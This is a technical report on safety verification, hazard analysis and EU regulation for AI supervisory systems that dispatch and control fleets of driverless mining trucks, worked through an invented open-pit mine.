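# Verifying and Explaining AI Systems That Supervise Fleets of Autonomous Industrial Machines

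## How a supervisory system runs a fleet of machines

An autonomous industrial fleet is a group of driverless machines, such as haul trucks, warehouse vehicles or inspection robots, that share a site and take orders from the same software. This software, called the supervisory system, assigns work and routes, gives machines permission to enter stretches of road, and issues stop orders. A few people monitor it from a control room, which may be far from the machines. In mining, driverless haulage began in 2008 at the Gabriela Mistral copper project in Chile and reached Rio Tinto's iron ore operations in Western Australia the same year, according to Mining Technology's *Komatsu pairs autonomous haulage system with LTE networks*. Rio Tinto's fleet grew from five trucks to 95 by the end of 2017.

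Anyone who builds or approves such a system has to show that its orders are safe and that the people in charge can find out why it gave them. Both tasks depend on who or what makes each decision.

### Three layers

The lowest layer is the machine controller, the software and hardware that drive one machine, sense obstacles and brake. It works in fractions of a second. The supervisory system sits above it and makes decisions that take seconds or minutes and involve more than one machine, such as which truck goes to which shovel next (known as dispatch) or which truck may enter a junction. The human supervisor sits at the top and is responsible for watching the fleet and intervening, which includes dealing with decisions the software cannot make and some that it has made badly.

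Designers have some freedom over where the first layer ends and the second begins. Ishimoto and Hamada (2020), in *Safety Concept and Architecture for Autonomous Haulage System in Mining*, describe two extremes. In one, a central server could control everything down to each truck's actuators, which leaves little equipment on the truck but makes every manoeuvre depend on the radio. In the other, each truck could pick its own target and route, which needs less radio communication but makes it hard to run the fleet efficiently. Their employer, Hitachi Construction Machinery, chose a design between the two, in which office software picks destinations and keeps vehicles apart, while each truck follows its route and brakes for obstacles on its own.

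The supervisory system is often more than one product. A fleet management system may dispatch the trucks and keep the production figures while an autonomous haulage system from another company drives them. The international standard ISO 23725, *Autonomous system and fleet management system interoperability* (2024), defines the messages the two systems exchange, including maps and task assignments. Wenco (2026), a fleet management vendor that championed the standard, explains that it leaves each site to decide which system plans the trucks' paths and which manages the traffic rules. The standard also leaves the requirements for safe operation to an agreement between the two suppliers. Wenco presents this openness as a strength because mines start out with different equipment, which seems fair. But an assessor cannot learn from conformity with ISO 23725 which program keeps two trucks apart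 at a junction, so someone at the site has to document it.

### An imaginary mine

One example is an open-pit mine with 40 driverless trucks and 4 shovels. The trucks carry waste rock to a dump and ore to a crusher, which has a single bay where one truck tips at a time. The road to the deepest shovel, Shovel 4, includes a single-lane ramp where two trucks cannot pass. Several manned vehicles, including a grader and a water truck, use the same roads. One human supervisor per shift watches the whole operation from a control room several hundred kilometres away.

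The mine and all its figures are invented. The mine is the worked example throughout this report because operators of real mines rarely publish their rules, maps and faults together.

### One haulage cycle

Truck 12 has just tipped its load at the crusher. It calculates its position from satellite navigation and an inertial sensor, then sends its position and empty status to the supervisory system. The dispatch software compares the needs of the four shovels and assigns the truck to Shovel 4. Traffic control then plans the route as a chain of road sections on the mine's digital map, from the crusher down the ramp to the shovel.

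A truck needs permissions to drive its route. A permission from the supervisory system allows one machine to enter a stretch of road or a work area while conflicting machines stay out. Hamada and Saito's *Autonomous Haulage System for Mining Rationalization* describes Hitachi's version, which borrows a technique from the railways. A truck drives through the section it holds without needing to contact the centre. Near the end of the section, it requests the next one. If no other truck holds that section, the supervisory system grants the request and the truck carries on. Otherwise, the truck stops inside the section it already has.

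Truck 12 reaches the top of the ramp and requests permission to enter. The supervisory system refuses because Truck 30 is on its way up with a full load, so Truck 12 waits in a lay-by. If Truck 12 had waited on the section of road that Truck 30 needed next, neither could have moved again, a situation called a deadlock. Once Truck 30 has left the ramp, the supervisory system releases Truck 30's permission and grants the ramp to Truck 12. Truck 12 drives down, matching its position against the map and watching for obstacles, and takes its place at the shovel. After it is loaded, it returns the same way and also needs permission to enter the crusher bay.

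The grader fits this scheme badly because nobody can specify its route in advance. Hamada and Saito's solution is a screen in the driver's cab that shows the sections already allotted to trucks, plus a buffer area that the system projects ahead of the grader. When the buffer overlaps a truck's section, the system warns the driver and orders the truck to slow or stop. Separation between a truck and the grader therefore depends partly on the driver reading the screen, whereas software enforces the separation between trucks.

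### What the radio carries, and what happens when it drops

Trucks send positions, load states, faults and requests for permission, and they receive maps, assignments, permissions and orders to slow or stop. Manned vehicles also report their positions. This traffic limits how many machines one site can run. Using permissions eases the limit because the centre does not need a constant stream of positions. Hamada and Saito estimate that a given radio network can support about 1.7 times as many vehicles with permissions as with real-time tracking of every truck. This figure is a developer's calculation for one assumed mix of trucks and manned vehicles, and it would change with the mix.

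Permissions also make a lost link simple to handle, because a truck that receives no new permission stops before the end of the section it holds. It can keep moving until then, out of reach of any order from the centre. At 40 kilometres an hour, a truck with 300 metres of its section left can drive for another 27 seconds. The supervisory system has to keep the section closed to everyone else until it knows where the truck has stopped.

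Ishimoto and Hamada send the last-resort stop order over a separate radio system instead of the main network. Manned vehicles carry a stop switch that signals the truck directly, and the same equipment makes a truck slow down when a manned vehicle comes near. Both are safety functions, meaning their failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. The switch should still work if the main network fails or the traffic software crashes.

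A machine's safe state is the condition it goes to when something is wrong. For a truck, that usually means standing still, but people nearby can easily misread a stopped truck. *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from the Western Australian mining regulator DMIRS, describes two trucks that had stopped only because other vehicles had lost contact, and that drove off as operators came to board them.

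### Where such fleets work

Open-pit haulage has some of the best-documented fleets. At Roy Hill, an iron ore mine in Western Australia, the equipment maker Epiroc converted 78 manual haul trucks to driverless operation, 54 of them built by Caterpillar and 24 by Hitachi. When Epiroc announced the conversion in October 2025, 60 of the trucks were operating autonomously (Epiroc, 2025). *LinkOA delivers at scale* (Epiroc, 2026) reports that by January 2026 the fleet had moved more than 300 million tonnes in over 1.2 million cycles and 7 million kilometres, an average of about 250 tonnes and just under 6 kilometres per cycle. The total had passed 500 million tonnes by November, according to *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (The Construction Index, 2026). *Roy Hill enters second decade of running Pilbara ore mine from Perth* (Shahid, 2026) gives a similar figure for the ore the mine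 has shipped since 2015, which is a different measure from the tonnage moved by the driverless trucks.

These production figures come from the companies involved. Epiroc's October announcement describes the kilometres as safely travelled but doesn't report the number of near misses, emergency stops or human interventions, which an assessor would want more than the tonnage.

According to *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales* (Gonzalez, 2026), the Chinese developer CiDi had shipped more than 1,900 autonomous mining trucks by August 2026. This is a cumulative count of deliveries, so it does not show how many trucks are at work or how large any one fleet is.

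Warehouse vehicles work under a similar division of labour in easier conditions. The floor is flat, the network is indoors, and a technician can usually walk to a stuck machine. But the vehicles run close together, so one that stops in an aisle soon holds up others.

Inspection robots for offshore wind farms and nuclear sites are at an earlier stage. In his thesis, *Symbiotic Multi-Robot Fleets for Scalable Resilient Cyber Physical Systems*, Mitchell (2024) observes that operators mostly test single robots on short jobs in controlled settings, with a team of engineers present. He proposes mixed fleets of robots that help one another during a mission and report to a person, using an architecture designed for up to 1,800 robots, sensors and assets. That figure is a capacity and includes every connected sensor, so it is not comparable to Roy Hill's 78 trucks.

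Underwater vehicles are the hardest to supervise because radio barely penetrates seawater. A vehicle without a cable relies on sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second. A message to a vehicle 3 kilometres away takes two seconds, and the reply takes two more. The vehicle therefore has to store most of its orders on board, and its safe state may be floating at the surface.

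### What distance changes

Roy Hill's control room is in Perth, some 1,100 kilometres from the trucks. The distance adds only about 6 milliseconds of delay over optical fibre. Radio links, busy networks and video processing add more. *Development and Validation of an Integrated LiDAR-Camera System for Real-Time Monitoring* (2026), a paper on underground longwall mining, cites research in which remote operation often works well with a delay of around 100 milliseconds and remains usable at 0.4 to 0.5 seconds for some slow, controlled tasks. A truck at 40 kilometres an hour travels about 1 metre in 100 milliseconds and nearly 6 metres in half a second. Either delay is acceptable for dispatch, but half a second is too long to wait before braking for a person, so the machine controller handles that braking.

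Links also fail completely, especially underground. *Future Mining* (2026) describes mine networks that keep splitting into disconnected parts. One remedy is to have people and machines carry stored messages until they come within range of a receiver, but the messages may be out of date when they arrive. A late position report can do more harm than a missing one if the supervisory system treats it as current.

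A machine that loses its link can sometimes sensibly continue its task instead of stopping. *Underground Multi-robot Systems at Work* (2025) reports a trial in which one robot set a second in place and sent it a message to begin, and then the wireless network went off. The second robot finished positioning its legs, waited, and reported completion when the network returned. It could do so because its task was short and needed nothing more from anyone else. A haul truck that carried on to its destination, by contrast, could enter roads that the supervisory system had granted to other vehicles.

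When Truck 12 stops, it has no driver to climb down and look, so somebody has to drive out to it through an area where 39 other trucks are moving. The Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), the state's code of practice, notes that access and communication can be difficult in an emergency. Under the code, a member of the autonomous mining team should brief the emergency crew before it enters, and may have to escort it. The code also lists the risk that someone will restart a vehicle remotely without knowing what is around it. It does not cover remote operations centres, which is a large omission for mines that are now run from a distant city. In other jurisdictions, the law may limit which orders can be given remotely.

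### Ways of making the decision

The dispatch software can choose a shovel for Truck 12 in four broad ways, which differ a good deal in how easily anyone can check the result.

The simplest way to assign machines is a hand-written rule, such as "send each empty truck to the nearest shovel with room". Hitachi's system has an even more basic option, which repeatedly sends a truck to the same preset destination. An engineer can read a rule like this and often prove things about it, but it may still produce poor assignments. Suppose Trucks 12 and 15 are both empty, and Shovels 1 and 2 have room for one truck each. Truck 12 is 4 minutes from Shovel 1 and 5 from Shovel 2. Truck 15 is 5 minutes from Shovel 1 and 12 from Shovel 2. If the rule assigns Truck 12 first, that truck goes to Shovel 1 and Truck 15 must go to Shovel 2, for a total of 16 minutes of driving. Swapping the two assignments would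 reduce the total to 10 minutes.

Optimisation would find the better plan. An engineer writes down an objective to minimise and some constraints, and a solver searches for the best plan that satisfies them. Let c(i, j) be the minutes truck i needs to reach shovel j, and let x(i, j) be 1 if the truck goes there and 0 if it does not. The solver minimises the sum of c(i, j) · x(i, j) over all trucks and shovels, on condition that each truck has exactly one destination and no shovel gets more trucks than it has room for. This is trivial with two trucks, but forty trucks and four shovels allow up to 4^40 plans, about 10^24, so a practical solver cannot try each one. The plan with the lowest total travel time can still be a bad one if the objective leaves something out. For example, if it ignores the grader working on the road to Shovel 2, the solver may send trucks into the grader's path.

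A learned model gets its behaviour from data. It might supply the c(i, j) by predicting travel times from past shifts, or it might pick the shovel directly after training in a simulator. No line of code contains the reason for its choice. In conditions absent from the training data, such as the first heavy rain of the year, it can predict poorly with no visible sign of a problem.

A language model is a learned model trained on text, and it can take requests in ordinary words. For example, when the human supervisor types that the grader needs the ramp for twenty minutes, the model proposes closing the ramp and reassigning the trucks. This is useful for requests that no programmer foresaw. But a language model is also the hardest of the four to check, because any sentence is a possible input and a wrong proposal can read as well as a right one.

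Mining's established safety methods suit written rules much better than learned behaviour. *System Safety for Autonomous Mining* (2021), by an industry working group of the Global Mining Guidelines Group, concludes that functional safety, the discipline of ensuring that equipment responds correctly to its inputs, does not adequately cover non-deterministic systems. The term "non-deterministic" is a little loose, since a trained model with fixed settings can return the same answer to the same input every time. Such a model is hard to cover because nobody can list its answers in advance.

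One supervisory system can combine all four methods. At the imaginary mine, a learned model predicts travel times, an optimiser uses these predictions to assign trucks, a language model turns the supervisor's typed requests into proposals, and only hand-written rules grant permissions.

### Verification, validation and related terms

Verification checks a system against its specification. An engineer at the mine verifies the ramp rule by showing that the software never grants the ramp to two trucks at once. Validation checks that the specification suits the real place and purpose. If a surveyor had put the top of the ramp 30 metres too low on the map, the software would release the ramp while a truck was still on the last 30 metres, even though it met its specification. A test drive with surveying equipment would find this error, which verification would miss.

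Assurance means giving other people good grounds for confidence in a system. This usually involves producing an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. For the ramp, the case would combine the proof of the rule, the survey of the map, and the results of brake tests.

Trustworthiness means deserving reliance, which is different from being relied on. After a hundred shifts without an emergency, the human supervisor may well trust a remote stop order that has never worked, because nobody has needed to use it and so nobody has noticed that it fails.

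Explainability is the degree to which people can find out why a system decided as it did. The supervisor might ask why Truck 12 waited at the ramp instead of going down ahead of Truck 30. This calls for a contrastive explanation, which compares the decision with a named alternative. In this case, the explanation is that Truck 30 already held the permission. The explanation must also be faithful, meaning it cites the factors that actually produced the decision. If the software had held Truck 12 because of a brake fault, the answer about Truck 30 would still sound sensible, and the supervisor would not know to send a mechanic.

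## Deciding what the supervisory system may command

A designer first has to decide which safety functions each machine performs alone and which depend on the supervisory system. Timing settles some of these decisions. For example, a truck should brake for a person on its own because a command from the supervisory system could arrive too late. Other decisions depend on where the information is available. Truck 12, at the top of the ramp, cannot detect Truck 30 around the bend, but the supervisory system tracks both. Either the trucks or the supervisory system could be responsible for keeping them apart, and the choice determines how much software has to be proven safe.

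### Two designs for the ramp

In one design, the supervisory system only optimises destinations and routes, and each truck uses its own sensors and brakes to avoid collisions. In the other, the supervisory system keeps the trucks apart by never giving two of them permission to be on the ramp at the same time.

Suppose the trucks drive at 40 kilometres an hour, or 11.1 metres a second. A truck's controller takes t = 1 second to react, and on a wet ramp its brakes slow it by a = 1.5 metres per second every second. The stopping distance at speed v is

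d = v·t + v²/(2a) = 11.1 + 11.1²/3 ≈ 52 metres.

Two trucks driving towards each other therefore need about 105 metres to stop. If the bend limits their sensors to 60 metres, they will collide. To avoid this, each truck would have to stop within 30 metres, which limits its speed to about 29 kilometres an hour with no safety margin.

With that speed limit, a system that only optimises can be safe on the ramp. But the two trucks will stop nose to nose, and one will have to reverse, so the mine still needs central coordination to keep working, though not to prevent injuries.

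The builder of this design has to prove that every truck stays safe whatever destination it receives, including a wrong one. That means testing sensors and brakes on each gradient, in each kind of weather and with each load. The proof does not depend on how the optimiser chooses destinations, so the mine can replace the optimiser with a learned model and keep most of the evidence.

The optimiser still affects the risk, because it influences how often the trucks have to rely on their own obstacle detection. Suppose that detection fails once in 100,000 encounters. If the optimiser's routes cause 10 encounters a day, the mine can expect one failure about every 27 years. A new version that shortens routes by sending more trucks through shared junctions might cause 100 encounters a day, or one failure in less than 3 years. The builder therefore needs to limit the rate of encounters and check that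 the fleet stays within that limit.

If permissions keep the trucks apart, the builder has more to prove about the centre. The rules must never grant the ramp to two trucks at once, and the ramp on the map must cover all of the real ramp. Position reports must be correct and recent. The server must keep its record of which sections the trucks hold when it restarts, and each truck must be able to stop before its section ends. The server, the radio messages and the map become parts of a safety function, and a fault in any of them can affect all 40 trucks. In return, the trucks can take the bend at 40 kilometres an hour. The optimiser also needs little safety evidence, provided that it can request permissions but not grant them.

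The imaginary mine uses permissions and keeps obstacle detection on the trucks as a second layer. The code of practice from Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum recommends such layers of protection. But at this bend, the second layer would only slow the trucks before a head-on collision, not prevent it. The mine should either lower the speed limit there or accept that only the permission prevents the collision, and demand correspondingly strong evidence that the permission works.

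### Who may order what

The mine could divide its commands as follows.

| Command | Who may issue it | What the truck checks itself |
|---|---|---|
| Assign | The dispatch software or the human supervisor | The destination is on its map, and its load, fuel and brakes suit the job. It stays in its current section until it has a permission for the next. |
| Reroute | Traffic control, on its own or at the human supervisor's request | The sections join up, and none exceeds its limits for width or gradient. Each still needs a permission. |
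| Grant passage | Only the hand-written permission rules. The human supervisor can withhold a permission but cannot grant one. | The permission names this truck, is recent and matches its map version. The truck can stop before the section ends. |
| Slow | The supervisory system, the human supervisor or the equipment in a nearby manned vehicle | The new limit is lower than the present one. |
| Stop | The supervisory system, the human supervisor, anyone with a stop switch, or the truck's own controller | Nothing before braking. Afterwards, it checks that it is standing still and holds the brake. |
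| Restart | The supervisory system after a routine wait for a permission. After any other stop, the human supervisor, once someone has confirmed that the area is clear. | The fault has gone, the sensors work and the permission is still valid. It sounds a warning and waits before moving. |
| Change map | A surveyor prepares the change, a second person approves it, and the supervisory system distributes it. | The file is intact and comes from the right sender, the version matches the server's, and its measured position fits the new map. Otherwise, it stays where it is. |

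Stopping a machine is deliberately easier than restarting it, because an unnecessary stop usually loses a few minutes of production, while an unwanted start can kill a mechanic. Western Australia's reporting rules are similarly asymmetric. The Department of Mines and Petroleum lists a machine's failure to stop on command as a reportable incident, whether the command came from the control room or the machine's own controller. It also lists a start without an "all clear" and a failure to change speed or direction, but not a failure to start.

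Changing the map should require the strictest approval because it changes what every permission means. If section 41 ends before the junction on the server's map but after it on Truck 12's, the truck will cross the junction while following all the rules it has been given. PACE Today describes a collision between a driverless truck and a manned water cart that slightly injured the cart's driver and badly damaged the truck. The findings included inadequate change management for planning and assigning roads in the control system. The cart's display showed the trucks' paths, but its driver did not know what the truck was about to do.

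The checks in the right-hand column protect against a faulty or compromised supervisory system only if they run on the truck and use data that the truck has measured or stored itself. If the truck relies on the server to validate permissions, a server that wrongly issued a permission can also wrongly confirm it.

### What the EU Machinery Regulation allows

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines sold or put into service in the EU. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive that assumed each machine had a driver or operator responsible for its movement. Annex III of the new regulation covers machines without such a person. It defines a supervisor as "a person responsible for the supervision of autonomous mobile machinery" and the supervisory function as a device through which this person remotely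 receives information and alerts and gives "limited orders", without having to watch all the time. Neither definition covers software that gives orders by itself.

Section 3.2.4 limits the orders to stopping the machine, starting it, and moving it to a safe position and state. The supervisor may give these orders only when they can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. The information they receive must give a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and alert them to dangers that need their intervention. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

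The condition about sight, read literally, also applies to stopping, so a console that had lost its camera picture would have to block a stop order. This is probably not intended, since section 1.2.1 requires that nothing impede the stopping of moving parts. A designer can avoid the problem by making the truck stop by itself when the picture or the link fails.

It is also unclear what counts as seeing "indirectly". A camera on Truck 12 would show a mechanic standing by the wheel, but a map would show the mechanic only if the mechanic carried a transmitter. For restarts, the mine would be wise to require a camera view or a report from someone on site. If a network failure stops all 40 trucks and each check takes a minute, one human supervisor needs 40 minutes to restart the fleet. The mine could skip some of these checks, because Section 1.2.3 allows a machine in automatic mode to restart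 without intervention if this does not create a hazard, but it would have to show which stops meet that condition.

Section 3.3 requires the control system of an autonomous machine to perform the safety functions "by itself", even when a supervisor orders an action remotely. A start order therefore cannot override Truck 12's obstacle detection. Under section 3.3.3, the machine must work in an enclosed zone with protection around its edge, carry devices that detect people, animals and other obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment requires it.

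The regulation also requires that neither losing nor restoring a connection lead to a hazardous situation, and that the machine not start unexpectedly. This would rule out events like the one in Western Australia in which two stopped trucks drove off as operators came to board them.

### What it leaves open for dispatch

Section 3.2.4 seems unlikely to cover every remote order. An order to fetch the next load from Shovel 4 is not a stop, a start or a move to safety, so if the section covered every order, no supervisory system could dispatch trucks in the EU. But the EU has rules for machines that work as a group. Article 3 treats several machines as a single piece of machinery if their builder has arranged and controlled them to "function as an integral whole" for the same purpose. On this reading, section 3.2.4 limits the human supervisor's console, while the dispatch software belongs to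 the fleet's control system.

Under this reading, faults and logic errors in the control system must not lead to hazardous situations, and the risk assessment must include the interactions between the machines. Someone must also act as the manufacturer of the whole fleet. A company that builds machinery for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so a mine that connects one supplier's trucks to another's dispatch software may have that role.

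But it's uncertain whether 40 trucks that could each work alone form an integral whole. If they don't, "control system" in section 3.3 means the equipment on one truck, and that truck has to perform its safety functions without the server. The mine's permissions might then count as an extra precaution but not as the required protection. A cautious designer would satisfy both readings. The trucks would reject any movement without a permission and drive slowly enough to stop for whatever their sensors find, which means 29 kilometres an hour at the bend.

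Official guidance may settle some of this. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety software company, one working group on the guide to the new regulation deals with autonomous mobile machines, and another deals with AI-powered safety functions and software as a safety component.

### When a dispatch optimiser is a safety component

AI in machinery also falls partly under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which places its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws in two sections. The high-risk duties apply directly to products under Section A, but most of these duties do not apply directly to products under Section B, and the product law has to include equivalent requirements.

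The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. It requires the European Commission to add rules for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a measure that the Commission adopts itself but Parliament or the Council can block. The new rules must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a system is presumed to conform if its manufacturer follows the AI Act's standards.

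The AI Act's classification test still applies to machinery, but the amendment rewrote part of it. Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Article 6(1a) excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of purposes such as "performance optimisation" and "service efficiency". Under Article 6(1b), this exclusion does not apply to any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

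A dispatch optimiser whose provider defines its purpose as minimising driving time is therefore a safety component only if its failure would endanger someone, which depends on the rest of the mine's system. At the imaginary mine, the optimiser could mistakenly send all 40 trucks to Shovel 4, but the permission rules would limit the result to a long queue. In a mine that had no permission rules and kept trucks apart by timing their routes, the same mistake could put two trucks on the ramp together, so the same optimiser could be a safety component there but not at the imaginary mine.

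The harder case is an optimiser that raises encounters from 10 to 100 a day. No single assignment is dangerous, but the expected number of collisions rises tenfold. The legal text sets no threshold for when such an increase "would endanger" people. A provider that wants to rely on the exclusion should at least construct the worst assignments it can, send them to the permission layer, and record what happens, including how often the trucks have to brake for one another.

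The test could also cover the mine's language model. If the model can reopen the road by itself and misreads "the grader is still on the ramp", its failure endangers the grader's driver. If it can only propose reopening and a separate check finds the grader, the argument for excluding it is much stronger.

Being a safety component makes an AI system high-risk only if an outside body must also assess the product's conformity. The Machinery Regulation's list of products with special assessment procedures does not name haul trucks, but it does include machinery with embedded machine-learning systems that have "self-evolving behaviour" and ensure safety functions. A learned person-detector might meet this description, while an optimiser that is dangerous only when it fails might not.

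The European Union's Machinery Regulation and AI Act define "safety component" differently. Under the Machinery Regulation, software qualifies only if it is designed or intended to fulfil a safety function, its failure would endanger people, and its supplier places it on the market independently. Under the AI Act, either the safety purpose or the danger is enough. An optimiser could therefore be a safety component under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation. The hand-written permission rules could be one under the Machinery Regulation only, since they have a safety purpose but probably are not AI.

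### The dispute over the change

In recital 42, the European Union justifies moving machinery by arguing that manufacturers might otherwise face duplicate requirements and that machinery needs rules suited to its sector. For example, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments for an AI safety component and the complete machine. Recital 7 gives a separate reason for the new definition: the old one risked classifying too many systems as high-risk.

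The European Trade Union Confederation disagrees, arguing in Social Europe that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication and that the move leaves workers without specific AI safeguards until 2028. It says standards cannot fill the gap because they explain how to meet legal requirements but cannot create them. It also fears that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems such as a forklift's AI-supported emergency brake.

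The last fear looks misplaced under the adopted text. An emergency brake exists to prevent injuries, and its failure endangers people, so it meets both parts of the definition. The complaint about the delay is partly right. The law firm Cooley gives 2 August 2027 as the original date for high-risk AI in products such as machinery and 2 August 2028 as the new one. The same amendment postponed the duties for products that stayed under the AI Act, so moving machinery out of the Act adds no further delay if the Commission meets its deadline. Workers must still wait a year longer than originally planned, and nobody yet knows what the replacement rules will contain.

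The unions have a stronger case on standards. Manufacturers can already claim a presumption of conformity with AI requirements that the Commission has not yet written. The Machinery Regulation itself does require a record of the safety software's decisions for autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour, and the manufacturer must make it possible to keep that record for a year. However, the record serves only to demonstrate conformity to an authority that asks for it. The unions' example is a forklift driver who wants to know why the brake did not engage, and this rule gives the driver no right to see the data.

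### Guidance from mining and nuclear work

The international mining standard ISO 17757:2019 accommodates dispatch more easily than the Machinery Regulation does. The standard, which ISO confirmed in 2024, covers the safety of autonomous and semi-autonomous earth-moving and mining machines and the systems around them. NSW Resources' *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant Guideline* reproduces its definition of autonomous mode, in which the machine performs all its safety-critical functions for its defined operations without operator interaction. A note to the definition allows the operator to provide a destination. Sending Truck 12 to Shovel 4 is therefore an ordinary input under the ISO standard, while justifying the same command under the Machinery Regulation requires an argument about what section 3.2.4 covers.

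Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum published its code in 2015, while ISO 17757 was still in development, after a joint workshop to keep the two consistent. A court can use the code as evidence of what people know about a hazard, but a mine may choose another method that is at least as safe. Under the code, suppliers should tell the mine about the risks that remain in their system, and the mine should check the servers, radios and positioning equipment it provides.

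The code's most useful test for allocating functions is that an autonomous mine should be at least as safe as a manned one, even after the machines lose contact with the primary control system. Permissions can meet this test on the ramp because they already allow for a lost link. The test is harder to meet around the grader, because when the network fails, its driver's screen goes out of date and the server can no longer order nearby trucks to slow. Truck drivers in a manned mine could still see the grader, so driverless trucks need either sensors that detect it as well as a driver would or a direct radio link to it.

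The nuclear industry has more detailed guidance on how designers should build the software. Luckcuck, Dennis and Fisher wrote the white paper *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021) with Frost, White and Styles of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation. It gives principles for design, verification, operation, maintenance, recovery and decommissioning. The last two matter more where people cannot reach a broken robot. Luckcuck's *Developing Guidelines for Autonomous Systems in Hazardous Environments* presents the white paper as an addition to existing standards, for systems that lend themselves to strong verification and validation. *Can we use autonomous robotic systems in hazardous environments?* (Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck, 2022) likewise calls for greater transparency and easier verification.

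The nuclear approach requires more of a designer than the mining code does. Under the mining code, a mine in Western Australia could put dispatch and permissions in one large program and rely on good controls around it. A designer following the nuclear approach would have reason to separate them, so that engineers could verify the permission rules without understanding the optimiser. The white paper also discusses mixed-criticality systems, in which functions of different importance share equipment. At the mine, running the permission rules on their own computer would prevent a crash or memory fault in the optimiser from affecting them.

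A later paper for the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (Lee, White and colleagues, 2024) deals with AI more generally. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it covers how to manage a system by the consequences of its failure as well as by its level of autonomy. The distinction is helpful at the mine. The optimiser is highly autonomous, making thousands of choices a day that nobody reviews, but its mistakes mostly cause queues. The permission rules have no autonomy, yet an error in them could put two loaded trucks on the same ramp.

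## Finding the hazards that coordination creates

Engineers traditionally look for hazards one component at a time. In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they list a machine's parts, ask how each could fail, and trace the consequences. This works for a truck's brakes, where an engineer can follow the effects of a leaking hose from part to part, but it works much less well for a fleet, because machines can collide even when they all meet their specifications.

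Suppose Truck 30 is 14 metres long and correctly reports the position of its satellite antenna, which is at the front. The traffic software's specification requires it to release the ramp when a truck's reported position passes the top. The software does so, and then grants the ramp to Truck 12 while most of Truck 30 is still on it. Testing the truck and the software separately would find no fault, because the error is in what one team assumed about the other team's position data.

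The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists the conditions under which engineers can analyse components separately and combine the results. The components must operate independently, behave the same alone as together, and have no feedback loops, and an analyst must be able to examine the interactions between components one pair at a time. A fleet breaks all of these conditions. For instance, the trucks share a map, and a queue at the crusher changes the assignments, which then change the queue. Checking trucks in pairs can also miss a deadlock. If Truck 12 needs the section that Truck 15 holds, Truck 15 needs Truck 30's, and Truck 30 needs Truck 12's, none of them can move, although any two could get past each other if the third were absent.

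Most of the handbook's examples come from aerospace. The landing legs of the Mars Polar Lander produced false sensor signals as they unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody put it in the software requirements. The software registered a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface, even though every part worked as designed.

### A method built around commands

Leveson developed STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to find accidents of this kind. The analyst studies commands instead of parts. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2020) sets out four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios.

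Analysts define the purpose of the analysis by listing losses and hazards. A loss is anything the people involved find unacceptable, such as an injury. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. Brake failure is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself, and naming causes this early tends to hide others. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. Inverting each hazard gives a constraint that the system must enforce.

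The control structure is a diagram of who commands what, with commands running down and feedback running up. Each controller, whether a person or a program, chooses commands using a process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls. Many accidents start when this model is wrong. Drawing the diagram can itself expose faults, such as a controller that does not receive the information it needs to choose the right command.

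The analyst then takes each command and looks for circumstances in which it would be dangerous. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019), which brings the method to vehicles that coordinate with one another, gives the four cases to check:

- giving the command
- not giving it
- giving it too early, too late or out of sequence
- applying it for too long or stopping it too soon

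The last step works out how each dangerous case could come about.

### Granting the ramp

At the imaginary mine, the losses are injury, damage to machines and lost production. The main hazard at the ramp is that two vehicles are on it at the same time and cannot pass each other. The matching constraint is that the ramp never holds more than one vehicle.

In the control structure, the permission rules command the trucks, and the human supervisor above the rules can withhold a permission. Position reports travel back up. The diagram shows two gaps. The rules have no command that stops the grader, because its driver only sees a screen, and they receive no feedback about the road surface.

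The command to analyse is "grant the ramp to Truck 12".

| The grant is | Dangerous when | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Given | Truck 30 or the grader is on any part of the ramp, or the surface is too slippery for Truck 12 to stop. | The software treats the ramp as occupied until it has evidence that the ramp is empty, and it receives a measure of grip. |
| Withheld | Truck 12 blocks the only way in for an ambulance and could clear it by driving down. | Trucks wait only in lay-bys that leave the road open. |
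| Mistimed | Truck 30's front has left the ramp but its rear has not. Or the radio delivers the grant a minute late, after the software has cancelled it and let the grader in. | The software uses the position of the truck's rear. Trucks reject old grants, and the ramp stays closed until Truck 12 confirms the cancellation. |
| Held too long or ended too soon | The permission expires while Truck 12 is standing halfway down behind a fallen rock. Or it stays in force after Truck 12 has left, and impatient staff override the software. | No permission expires by time alone. An override needs a check on site. |

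The row for withheld grants matters because software that refused every request would satisfy the constraint. Trucks would then accumulate in places where people have to go to retrieve them.

The last step is to work out why the software might grant access to an occupied ramp. Its record of the ramp may be wrong because the server restarted and lost the entry for Truck 30, because the map ends the ramp too early, or because someone at the console deleted a truck that had stopped transmitting. The record may also be right when the software grants access but become wrong a moment later, if Truck 30 loses its grip near the top and slides back. Proving the permission rule correct would not address any of these causes, because they arise from the information the rule receives or from what happens on the road afterwards.

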